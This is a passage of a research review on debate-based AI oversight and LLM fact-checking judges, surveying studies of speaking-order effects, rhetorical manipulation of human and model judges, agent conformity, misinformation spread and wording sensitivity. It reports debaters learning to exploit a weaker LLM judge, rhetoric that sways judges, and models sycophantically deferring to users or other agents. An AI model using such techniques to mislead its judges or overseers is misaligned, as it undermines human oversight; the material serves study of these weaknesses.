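*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found a large order effect in a study of 369 human judges, but its design makes the cause uncertain. The researchers generated debates about four short detective stories with known solutions, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants read only the debate, not the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. A correct choice earned an extra 50 cents.

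Each debate had six turns. The two sides described the case, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other, and the same side went first at every stage. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without rhetorical manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order only across stories, although they write that the balancing let them estimate the order's effect without confounding. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", and always second in "The Missing Briefcase" and "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy". The comparison of 63% with 41% therefore also compares two stories with two others, and the first two may just be easier.

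The stories differ in difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The truthful side spoke first in the two stories with the highest accuracy, as an order effect would predict. But if order had no effect and the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first had been chosen at random, they would have been the two easiest one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if each participant's order had varied independently of the story. With four stories, no analysis of this comparison can give a p-value below one in six.

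The participants' written answers give reason to suspect that differences between the stories affected the verdicts. In the necklace case, Fiona Duncan took the jewels, and her pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, 29 correctly accused her. Of the 16 who relied on something else, four did, and many of the others accused a colonel with large coat pockets. In the briefcase and trophy cases together, only three people cited physical evidence. A debate is easier to judge when the case contains a clue like the heel marks, and the briefcase and trophy cases, in which the truthful side spoke second, seem to have offered fewer such clues.

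There is also some evidence that the last two stories were not harder for all readers. Before the main study, six language models judged the four unmanipulated debates. They chose the culprit in five of 12 verdicts on the first two stories and in eight of 12 on the last two. People may favour the first speaker while these models don't, or people and models may notice different clues. Twenty-four verdicts on four texts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

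The fixed order is frustrating because it would probably have been easy to reverse. The prompt for a side's first accusation told the debater not to answer the opponent. For the rebuttals, the debater had to respond to a fixed statement of the opponent's claim, without using the opponent's actual wording. The speeches alternated on the page, but hardly any of them depended on the one before. The debate should still have been readable with the second side's speech printed first at each stage, and half the participants could have read it that way.

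### Rhetoric that favours one side

The study mainly tested whether rhetoric can change human verdicts, and its design is much stronger for that purpose. Liu and colleagues used four techniques. In the anchoring version, the speaker kept returning to one fact from the opening. In the fallacy version, the speaker made an error of reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two options. The jargon version stated ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, and the verbose version was longer and added a second supporting reason. Each technique appeared in two variants on each side of every story. With one plain debate per story, that made 68 debates.

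Only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal changed. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so a different reply can't explain a shift in the vote.

To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the probability of choosing the side that spoke first:

logit P(first side chosen) = α + βX

X is 1 when the manipulation is on the first side, −1 when it is on the second, and 0 when there is none. Half the difference between the predicted probabilities at X = 1 and X = −1 expresses β in percentage points. This was a shift of 8.6 points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving the manipulation from one side to the other changed the vote by about 17 points. Differences between the stories can't explain this, because both sides of every story received every technique.

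The model assumes that rhetoric helps both sides equally on the logit scale. The raw votes look different.

| Manipulated side | Participants | Chose the first side | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

When the first side used rhetoric, its share was four points lower than in the plain debates. Rhetoric on the second side raised that side's share from 29% to 50%. The first side may already have been so far ahead that it had few votes left to win. The plain debates also had only 72 readers, so the first side's 70.8% share in them may be too high by chance, in which case the symmetrical model is closer to the truth. The 17-point difference between the two manipulated conditions is reliable, but the study's estimates of how either compares with no manipulation are imprecise.

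Participants chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. As Liu and colleagues recognise, this difference mostly reflects the first side's existing popularity, rather than rhetoric working better from the first position. The same table shows that the first side was already more popular without any rhetoric. Speaking order may not be the cause either, because the accusers in a story never traded places and the first one may have had the better case.

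None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, with no evidence of a real difference among them. The verbosity effect is the hardest to call a bias, because the verbose speaker also gave another reason and more facts from the story, which a careful judge might properly give some weight. Jargon is a better example of a wording effect, since it was supposed to restate the same facts. Its estimate was 7.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

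Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect, which limits what can be concluded from the 8.6 points. The same six language models judged each manipulated version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The human result therefore applies to rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, which is probably stronger than what a debater would produce unprompted. For the same reason, the models' verdicts can't be used to estimate how often rhetoric sways an LLM judge.

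These results show how much a verdict can depend on a single generated text. In the trophy story, five of the six models chose the debater who accused the culprit in the plain debate. None did with one jargon version of the rival's speeches, while four did with the other, which was written to the same specification. An experiment that used only one of these versions would have found either a very large effect or almost none.

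Participants weren't good at noticing the techniques. They reported biased argument in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could identify the side that used manipulation. This group chose that side less often than the rest did (48% versus 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit, because the manipulative side was the truthful one in half the debates. Familiarity with the technique made no difference, and people who were highly confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time.

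Speaker order and rhetoric call for different precautions in a detector, because the developer sets the order and can swap it, while the debaters choose their own rhetoric. Training that rewards debaters for winning gives them an incentive to find techniques that mislead the judge. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use, so their results don't show how often a trained debater would discover them. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters rewarded by a weaker LLM judge learned to exploit that judge, even as accuracy on mathematical problems went up.

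## Speaking order when the agents settle the answer among themselves

Reversing the speaking order changes both what the debaters write and where each speech appears in the judge's transcript. Experiments in which the agents settle the answer themselves, without a judge, show how the order affects the debate itself. Their results seem to conflict, since the first speaker has the advantage in some and the last speaker in others.

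These agents can change their minds, while the Affirmative in DebateCV must defend the claim throughout. A detector's first speaker therefore can't persuade its opponent to switch sides, but it may still influence which points the opponent raises and how much the opponent concedes.

### An opening speech against a closing speech

Xu and colleagues gave 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks to teams of three agents. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the team's answer was the majority answer in the final round. The study used ten pairs of models, in which the stronger model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash.

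To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model every question on its own. Let a_S be the stronger model's solo answer, a_W the weaker model's, and a_F the team's final answer. A question counts only if a_S and a_W differ and a_F is one of the two, which was true of about 45% of questions. Then

influence of the stronger model = (counted questions with a_F = a_S) / (counted questions)

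The stronger model's influence was 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Team accuracy was 68.78% with the stronger model first and 66.43% with it last, both higher than the 62.32% it scored alone.

Moving the stronger model from first place to last changed the team's answers more than it changed their accuracy. A 21-point shift on 45% of the questions means that the team abandoned the stronger model's answer on at least 9% of all questions. Accuracy fell by only a quarter as much, since the stronger model is sometimes wrong when the two models disagree. Random variation can't explain the shift, because the stronger model had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 58.5 points.

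Writing out the two speaking orders, with S for the stronger model and W for a weaker one, shows how little separates them:

S W W S W W S W W S W W

W W S W W S W W S W W S

The second line is the first with its opening S moved to the end, so the experiment compares an opening speech with a closing one. The opening speech was worth more, probably partly because of the voting rule. No agent speaks after the closing speech, so it can change only the speaker's own vote, while an opening speech can influence two other agents over four rounds.

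When the stronger model spoke last, it also had to disagree with two agents. Those two agents ran on the same model at temperature zero, so the second presumably often repeated the first. Xu and colleagues didn't test the order W S W, in which the stronger model would have faced only one opposing answer on its first turn, so their result can't separate the advantage of speaking first from the pressure of an existing majority.

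One example is a question about what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the shaft's diameter. When it answered after two copies of the weaker Flash-Lite had chosen the key's thickness, it chose the thickness too and never put forward the shaft's diameter, so a judge reading that transcript would have found no argument for the correct answer.

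The researchers tried to correct this by prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable, to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning, and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. In the key debate, it then kept its answer, and both weaker agents switched to it in the second round. Over all questions, when the stronger model spoke last, the prompt raised accuracy by 1.64 points and the model's influence by 9.55. This recovered most of the accuracy lost by speaking last, but less than half of the influence. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well raised influence further, to 71.43%, but lowered accuracy from 68.08% to 67.23%, so the weaker agents' objections seem to have had some value. The remedy also requires a developer to know which agent is stronger, but a detector's two debaters often run on the same model.

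The order effect was larger when the models were closer in ability. Each additional point of difference in their solo accuracy reduced the effect on influence by about 0.4 points. Extrapolating this trend to two equally able models would give an effect of about 29 points, compared with 21 at the average gap. However, none of the ten pairs was evenly matched, and the estimate would still describe one agent against two.

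### Agents conform before they have answered

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested the same models in simultaneous and sequential debates, including two-agent debates, which have no majority. The models assigned blame in 1,000 contested dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, and each debate ended when they agreed or after four rounds.

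When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both answered without seeing the other's verdict, they agreed immediately on 66.1% of dilemmas. When they disagreed, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict, doing so in about one in 11 cases (3.1% of all dilemmas). When GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before giving its own, nearly 90% of the debates ended in the first round. Assuming its independent verdicts would have been the same as before, GPT-4.1 adopted Claude's verdict in roughly 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

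So GPT-4.1 tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but to adopt other agents' verdicts when it had not yet answered. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated both tendencies with a statistical model of all the debates. For GPT-4.1, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. If it would otherwise have chosen a verdict 20% of the time, it would choose it about 70% of the time after one other agent had done so.

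Among the other models, the multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly conformed within a round. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a multiplier of about 0.5, so it tended to move away from the verdict it had just read. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, it and Claude agreed in the first round only 40% of the time, less often than when they answered independently, so Claude may sometimes have moved away too.

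Speaking order also affected the final verdicts. In three-agent debates that GPT-4.1 opened and Claude closed, the group decided more than 70% of the time that the person who posted the dilemma was not to blame. That pattern disappeared when Claude spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and the models are now old, so the multipliers are a poor guide to current systems. But the contrast between the two formats is large enough that repeating the experiments would probably reproduce it.

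*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also found that agents kept their initial answer through a complete debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Telling an agent to oppose its partner led to open disagreement, but positions seldom changed. These results are consistent with the large order effects in sequential debate, because comparing an agent's first and last answers doesn't measure any influence on the first answer.

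There is some evidence that speaking order also affects agents that have an assigned position from the start, as a detector's debaters do. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley et al., 2025) ran debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. Another model rated each statement on a seven-point scale of agreement with a political proposition. Order had a statistically significant effect on the average ratings in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right in the opening statements and first rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did.

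By the closing statements, after ten rounds, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. This fading is less certain than the early effect. If Bandaru and colleagues pooled the two partisan openers for this comparison, lasting shifts to the right after Republican openings and to the left after Democratic ones could have cancelled out. They also found that announcing the closing statement moved the agents' attitudes, especially the Republican's, which could have hidden any remaining order effect. They don't report the effect's size at either stage.

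Which agent speaks first might therefore matter more for a detector that stops after one or two rounds than for one that runs for ten. Xu and colleagues still found a large effect after four rounds, though their agents could change sides.

### A misinformed agent that speaks last

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite advantage. Three copies of one model discussed questions of common sense, morality or fact. One copy had read a false passage supporting a wrong answer and treated it as ordinary context. The speaking order stayed the same throughout each discussion, but the misinformed agent's place in it varied randomly between questions.

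The researchers measured how often agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent after one turn held its answer after the next. This adoption rate was between 0% and 17% when the misinformed agent spoke first and between 24% and 62% when it spoke last.

The adoption rate can make the last speaker look more persuasive even if the first speaker persuades more agents. If the others read the earlier speeches of the same turn, as the fixed order suggests, a misinformed first speaker can persuade them before they give their first answer. The rate leaves those agents out because they never register as disagreeing, and covers only agents that have already read the wrong answer once and rejected it. When the misinformed agent speaks last, the others have all given their first answers without reading the wrong one.

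Suppose an agent adopts the wrong answer 40% of the time when it first reads it, and 10% of the time on a second reading if it resisted the first. For 100 agents that would otherwise have disagreed, the first two turns would go as follows.

| | Misinformed agent speaks first | Misinformed agent speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the wrong answer in turn 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Still disagree after turn 1 | 60 | 100 |
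| Adopt the wrong answer in turn 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Adoption rate | 10% | 40% |
| Total persuaded after two turns | 46 | 40 |

The last speaker's adoption rate is four times the first speaker's, although the first speaker has persuaded more agents. The percentages in this example are invented, and real first speakers may have persuaded fewer. Counting all the agents that ended up with the wrong answer, separately for each position of the misinformed agent, would show which position persuaded more.

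Becker and colleagues also show that the agent that read the false passage did more damage mainly because it disagreed more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. An agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of a dissenting agent that hadn't read the passage. On the moral questions, debate with one misinformed agent was 7 to 12 points less accurate than a vote among three agents that never read each other's answers, even though one of the three had read the same passage.

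The last speaker had a further advantage under one of the two rules Becker and colleagues used to choose the final answer. That rule, which they call consensus, took whatever answer the last speaker held at the end, while the other was a majority vote. A misinformed agent that never changes its mind and never persuades anyone would always lose a majority vote, but under consensus it would win whenever it spoke last, which is in a third of debates. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on the moral questions for all three models tested, and on common sense for one model. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last.

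### The same viewpoints in a different order

A last-speaker advantage may also come from recency, the tendency of a model to give more weight to whatever comes last in its input. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, using Du and colleagues' format, in which agents revise their independent answers after reading each other's. The researchers changed only the order in which the agents read the finished answers, so the effect they measured comes from presentation order.

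With ten agents and one round of revision, putting the correct answers last helped a small DeepSeek model most, raising its accuracy on questions about geometric shapes from 65.2% to 89.6%. GPT-4o-mini gained about four points on the same task and three on logic puzzles. Qwen-Plus, which already solved 94% of the logic puzzles, gained nothing on them.

A developer can't use this method directly, because it requires knowing which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues' practical version puts the majority's answer last. Its gains were smaller, at most 9.6 points, and it sometimes did worse than a majority vote without debate. For Qwen2.5-3B on the logic puzzles, it scored 50.0%, compared with 54.0% for the vote.

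In a second experiment, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to each of three logic puzzles, all written by Qwen2.5-7B. The same model then answered each puzzle after reading all 80 of its solutions.

| Puzzle | Correct solutions first, incorrect last | Incorrect solutions first, correct last | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage cars | 0% correct | 94% correct | 56% correct |
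| Fruit prices | 4% correct | 100% correct | 44% correct |
| Books on a shelf | 2% correct | 78% correct | 14% correct |

The model almost always followed the second block of solutions, and fewer than 40 were enough to reverse its answer. After 40 correct solutions, accuracy first fell below half when the model had also read nine incorrect ones for the cars, 12 for the fruit and seven for the books. The model can't have been following the majority, because the correct solutions still outnumbered the incorrect ones by more than three to one.

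The experiment used three puzzles and a small model, and no detector shows its judge 80 arguments. But it shows that position can decide an answer even when the texts and the number of arguments on each side stay the same.

### Why first and last speakers can both have an advantage

Differences in who reads a speech before answering explain much of the conflict. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, no other agent read the closing speech, so recency could not make it more persuasive. Two agents read the opening speech before answering, and agents that had not yet answered conformed most in the moral debates. Zhang and colleagues' agents read every viewpoint, including the last, before revising. In the misinformation study, the last speaker's answer was new to agents that had already answered, and under the consensus rule it was also the group's answer.

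The experiments support some parts of this account better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested recency directly by reordering fixed texts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared agents that answered before and after reading another verdict, which is good evidence of conformity in at least two models. Becker and colleagues applied both ways of reading out an answer. The role of the majority in the first-speaker advantage is still conjecture, as is the idea that the adoption rate misses agents persuaded in the first turn. Running the order W S W would help test the role of the majority. To help test the idea about the adoption rate, researchers could ask each agent for a private answer before it reads anything, as Xu and colleagues did, and then record every later change.

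A judge reads the closing speech before deciding, so adding one could shrink or reverse the advantage of speaking first, even if the debaters influence each other exactly as before. This would explain why the judgeless panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* sided with the opener while the GPT judges of recorded debates leaned towards the closing side. It would not explain the first-speaker advantage in the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues, if that advantage is real. A direct test would use one set of sequential debates, with each side opening half the time, and compare the agents' own vote with the verdict of a separate judge who reads the same transcripts.

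## Rewording the claim, the question or the argument

Reversing the speaking order gives the agents a different debate, while a change of wording can be as small as a single "not" in the judge's instructions. The change can be to the claim, the question that the judge answers about it, or the arguments. Whoever makes the claim chooses its wording, the developer writes the question, and the debaters write the arguments.

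| Reworded part | First wording | Second wording | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas." | "48% of Nigeria's current population lives outside urban areas." | Same verdict |
| Question | "Is the claim true?" | "Is the claim false?" | Opposite answers |
| Argument | "The 36% figure dates from 2008." | "The 36% figure is from 2008." | Same verdict |

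If a claim must be either true or false, "yes" is the right answer to exactly one of the two questions in the table. But if the judge may also find that there is not enough evidence, "Is 'supported' the right verdict?" and "Is 'refuted' the right verdict?" can both deserve a "no". Logicians call the first kind of pair contradictories and the second kind contraries, meaning that both statements can be false but not both true. Negating the claim itself should swap "supported" and "refuted" but leave "not enough evidence" unchanged.

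If a detector has only two verdicts and its judge breaks the rule for questions, the developer's phrasing decides the result. For example, if the judge answers "no" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?", the detector calls the claim false when the developer uses the first question and true when the developer uses the second.

### "Truthful" and "not truthful"

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) ran this test on 14 LLM judges. The part closest to fact-checking used 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The prompt told the judge it was a rigorous fact-checker and asked whether the answer was truthful. In a second run, it asked whether the answer was not truthful. The judge had to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale, and then answer "yes" or "no". The judges also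 answered similar pairs of opposite questions about whether a text was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection).

The table shows how often each judge contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions. The last column shows how far the judge's overall share of "yes" answers was above or below 50%.

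| Judge | Contradictions on truthfulness | Average over four tasks | Lean towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.6% | 7.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5% | 8.2% | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 8.0% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
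| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3% | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0% | 47.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 59.5% | −18.2 |

The three smallest models contradicted themselves more than half the time when judging truthfulness, which is worse than a judge that tossed a coin would do. Qwen 2.5 3B mostly answered "no" regardless of the question. Llama 3.1 8B, which He and colleagues trained to be DebateCV's Moderator, contradicted itself on almost a quarter of the answers.

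Hwang and colleagues measured noise for only one judge, GPT-5-mini, and it explains little of that judge's result. When they ran the judge three times on identical prompts, its decisions disagreed in 0.8% of cases, compared with an average of 5.7% after the rewording.

The leans look small, but they are large in relation to the number of contradictions. With Y for the share of items on which a judge answers "yes" twice and N for the share on which it answers "no" twice,

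contradiction rate = Y + N

lean towards "yes" = (Y − N)/2

Hwang and colleagues weight the lean by task size. With the same weighting, GPT-5's contradiction rate is 4.7%, and its lean of −1.4 points implies that N is about 3.7% and Y about 1.0%. So roughly four in five of GPT-5's contradictions were a double "no". For Llama 3.3 70B, the same calculation shows that roughly four in five were a double "yes". Judges in general also leaned towards "no" on the truthfulness task. A detector that asked GPT-5 "Is it true?" would therefore probably reject a few claims that it would accept if it asked "Is it false?"

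English grammar may account for some of these contradictions. A person who is asked "Is the answer not truthful?" and replies "No" might mean that it isn't truthful. The toxicity question avoids this problem by using "non-toxic", and GPT-5's contradiction rate there was only 2.1%, though toxic comments may simply be easier to recognise. GPT-5's rationales show that grammar doesn't explain all of the contradictions. In one jailbreak case, it assessed a response about stealing from a charity. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered "no" because the descriptions were too vague. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, it also answered "no", because setting up a fake charity was a specific tactic.

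These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones contradicted themselves much less often, so a current judge may do better. The judges also had no debate to read. Speeches on both sides might make a verdict depend less on the question, because the judge would see each side's case either way, but this experiment didn't test that.

Rewordings that don't involve negation can also affect a judge's verdict. Yagubyan compared a prompt that began "You are an impartial judge" with one that began "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator", running each 20 times on ten questions. The majority verdict changed on several of them. However, the second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, which may have changed how the judge reasoned. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey reports that minor changes in phrasing or label style could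 move a judge's preference between two responses by 5 to 10 percentage points or more.

### "Should" and "should not"

The most striking figures on negation come from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal to accept or reject. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. One version of the proposal was that he should rob the store, and the other was that he should not. The models had to answer "agree" or "disagree" 30 times per version.

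A coherent model that agrees with one version should disagree with the other, so its two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%. Over all 14 dilemmas, four small open models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, a total of 47%. The total was just over 90% for eight US commercial models and 116% for four Chinese models. A model could reject both versions because it considers an action permissible but not required, but human coders found only one such view in a sample of 198 responses.

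On the robbery dilemma, the US models agreed with "should not" only 2% of the time. They may have written "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to object so strongly to the idea that a man shouldn't rob a store. The prompt didn't define what agreement referred to, and it required the decision before the reasoning, so a model couldn't use its reasoning to work out which word to write.

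The human coding supports this reading. Elkins and Chun counted a response as endorsing the action if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not". The coders found that 39 of the 102 sampled responses counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and that 25 of those 39 opposed it. Averaged over the 16 models, the automatic count of endorsements rises from about 28% with "should" to about 42% with "should not". The estimate based on human coding falls from 34% to 26%. This fall may be due to chance because so few responses were coded, but the automatic count clearly exaggerates how far the models' moral views moved.

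In 13% of the coded responses, the stated decision contradicted the model's own reasoning. The rate was 32% for the small open models and at most 4.5% for either commercial group. If a detector reads only the final label, a judge that reasons correctly but writes the wrong label still gives the user the wrong verdict. This error is easier to fix than faulty reasoning, though, because the developer can replace "agree" and "disagree" with labels such as "supported" and "refuted", whose meaning doesn't depend on how the question is phrased.

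### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can favour one answer without containing a negation. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing QA* with cases from law, finance and medicine. In one legal case, a customer asks whom to name in a small-claims action against a national chain, and the correct category is "courts". The researchers asked some questions that named the correct category, such as "Is this a courts question?", and others that named a wrong one, such as "Is this a consumer question?" They also used negated forms like "This is not a courts question, correct?" The nine open models they tested had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning.

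No model answered every yes-or-no question about even one case correctly, but this is a hard standard to meet. Each case had about 63 questions, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole case right only about 4% of the time. The models were nonetheless inaccurate as well as inconsistent. Their average accuracy on these questions was between 52% and 61%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%, because the correct answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no".

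The multiple-choice version is more informative. The model chose among four categories or diagnoses, and each case had about 33 questions. Phi-4 averaged 59.7% accuracy and got every question right on 35.2% of cases. Gemma 3 4B averaged 48.4% but got every question right on only 1.4%. If errors were independent, either model would almost never get a whole case right, so the errors must have clustered in certain cases. Phi-4 answered correctly on about a third of the cases however the question was worded, and on the rest the wording could make a difference.

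The version with four options also allowed a neutral question, on which the models scored 55% to 62%. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90% when the question named the correct option, and fell for seven of the nine models when it named a wrong one. Mistral 7B was right 85.2% of the time when a neutral question came with a misleading reason, but only 27.5% of the time when the question itself named a wrong option. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 67.4% and 61.0%.

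Fact-checking questions always state a possible answer, such as the 52% in "Is it true that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas?" If judges lean towards the stated answer, a detector that gave its judge only the claim would accept too many claims. A debate might reduce this problem, since the Negative states the opposite answer just as explicitly.

The direction of such effects is hard to predict. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight models on questions about two people from different social groups. The text didn't contain enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer was "unknown". On average, the models' bias towards stereotypes was about twice as large when the question asked about something negative. But in a second test, which checked whether the models responded harmfully to prompts involving a stereotype, all eight did worse when the prompt was phrased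 positively.

Some of these tasks resemble fact-checking more than others. The legal cases are fairly close because the model must apply a definition to a text that contains the relevant facts, and an expert has settled the answer. The "unknown" questions resemble claims for which a detector should return "not enough evidence". The moral dilemmas are the furthest away because, unlike questions about a population figure, they have no correct answer to keep the model's response stable. Answering in a few words without reasoning is also far from what a debate judge does. Of these experiments, the truthfulness test by Hwang and colleagues is the best guide to the size of the effect in a fact-checker, even though its judges had no evidence to read.

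### The same argument from a different speaker

The wording around an argument can also affect how a judge treats it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where two models gave different answers. They then showed one model the other's answer and complete reasoning, either as a user's reply to the answer it had just given or alongside its own answer in a new prompt that asked it to choose the more accurate one.

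On average, the models accepted the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it came from a user and 43.6% of the time when it was presented side by side. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% and 56.5%) and smaller for GPT-4.1 (36.2% and 26.5%). GPT-4o-mini accepted the counterargument less often from a user (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

Kim and Khashabi also varied the user's reply.

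| What the model received | Accepted the other answer | Accepted it when its own was correct |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| Full reasoning, formal wording | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% |
| About half of the reasoning, formal wording | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Answer only, formal wording | 24.1% | 16.4% |

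The first and last rows both give no reason for the answer, but the models accepted it 60 percentage points more often in the first. The formal prompt asked them to assess the reply alongside their own earlier analysis. "The answer should be C" sounds like a correction from someone who knows the answer, so the models may have treated it as an instruction.

The change of format affected accuracy much less than it affected the verdicts. The models started out wrong in about half the cases, and in those cases the other answer was correct. Switching more often after a user's reply therefore corrected more errors as well as causing more. By a rough calculation from the switching rates, average accuracy was less than 2 points higher after side-by-side judging than after a user's full rebuttal. A developer who compared only accuracy could easily miss the large change in verdicts.

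This experiment changes more than wording. In the conversation, the model is defending its own earlier answer, which an independent debate judge doesn't have, and it also receives different instructions. The result may matter more for debaters and for agents that settle on an answer among themselves, since programs often pass one agent's speech to another as a user's message. Some of the conformity in debates without a judge could come from models deferring to another agent as they would to a user.

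In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton made a much smaller change. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me" in both the transcript and the list of possible answers. Everything the editors wrote stayed the same. Four models then answered three questions, and the table shows how often their answers matched the human annotations.

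| Question | Usernames only | Attacker called "Me" | Another editor called "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made the attack? | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

The name hardly affected whether the models noticed an attack, but it did affect whom they held responsible. The effect also varied much more between models than the averages show. When the attacker was "Me", Llama 3.1 8B identified the attacker correctly 24.1 points less often, while GPT-4.1 mini did so 0.8 points more often. On the question of blame, Llama dropped 19.6 points and GPT-4.1 mini dropped 2.1. The rise in the last column probably doesn't show better judgment. In a conversation between two people, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only choose the attacker, and the gain in identifying the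 attacker disappeared in conversations with six speakers.

Farzi and colleagues also repeated the test without the final message, which contained the attack. Of the blame judgments that matched the annotations when speakers had usernames, 40.6% no longer matched when the attacker was labelled "Me", though some of these changes must be noise because the models ran at temperature 0.7. On whether an attack occurred, 17.1% of the correct judgments became incorrect, yet the overall share of correct answers barely moved. The drop in average agreement on blame, from 48.2% to 38.3%, is therefore a safer measure of the effect than the share of judgments that changed.

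"Me" is a side label, like the names that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred in recorded debates, but it also seems to make the user a party to the dispute. A developer could introduce it by accident, for example by giving the judge a transcript that the software had prepared for one debater, with that debater's speeches under "Me". The experiment suggests that this would harm judgments about conduct, such as whether a side argued fairly, more than judgments about simple questions of fact.

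Labels for the date or author of an argument can have a similar effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), such labels shifted verdicts towards answers marked as recent or as the work of an expert. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, compared with 7% for "human" and "unknown". The judges' written explanations hardly ever mentioned the labels, so a developer who checked only the explanations would miss the effect. The date of the evidence can be relevant, and in the Nigeria debate the year 2008 is the reason to reject the 36% figure. But the date on which a debater wrote its speech has no bearing on how many people live in cities.

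### Whether two wordings mean the same thing

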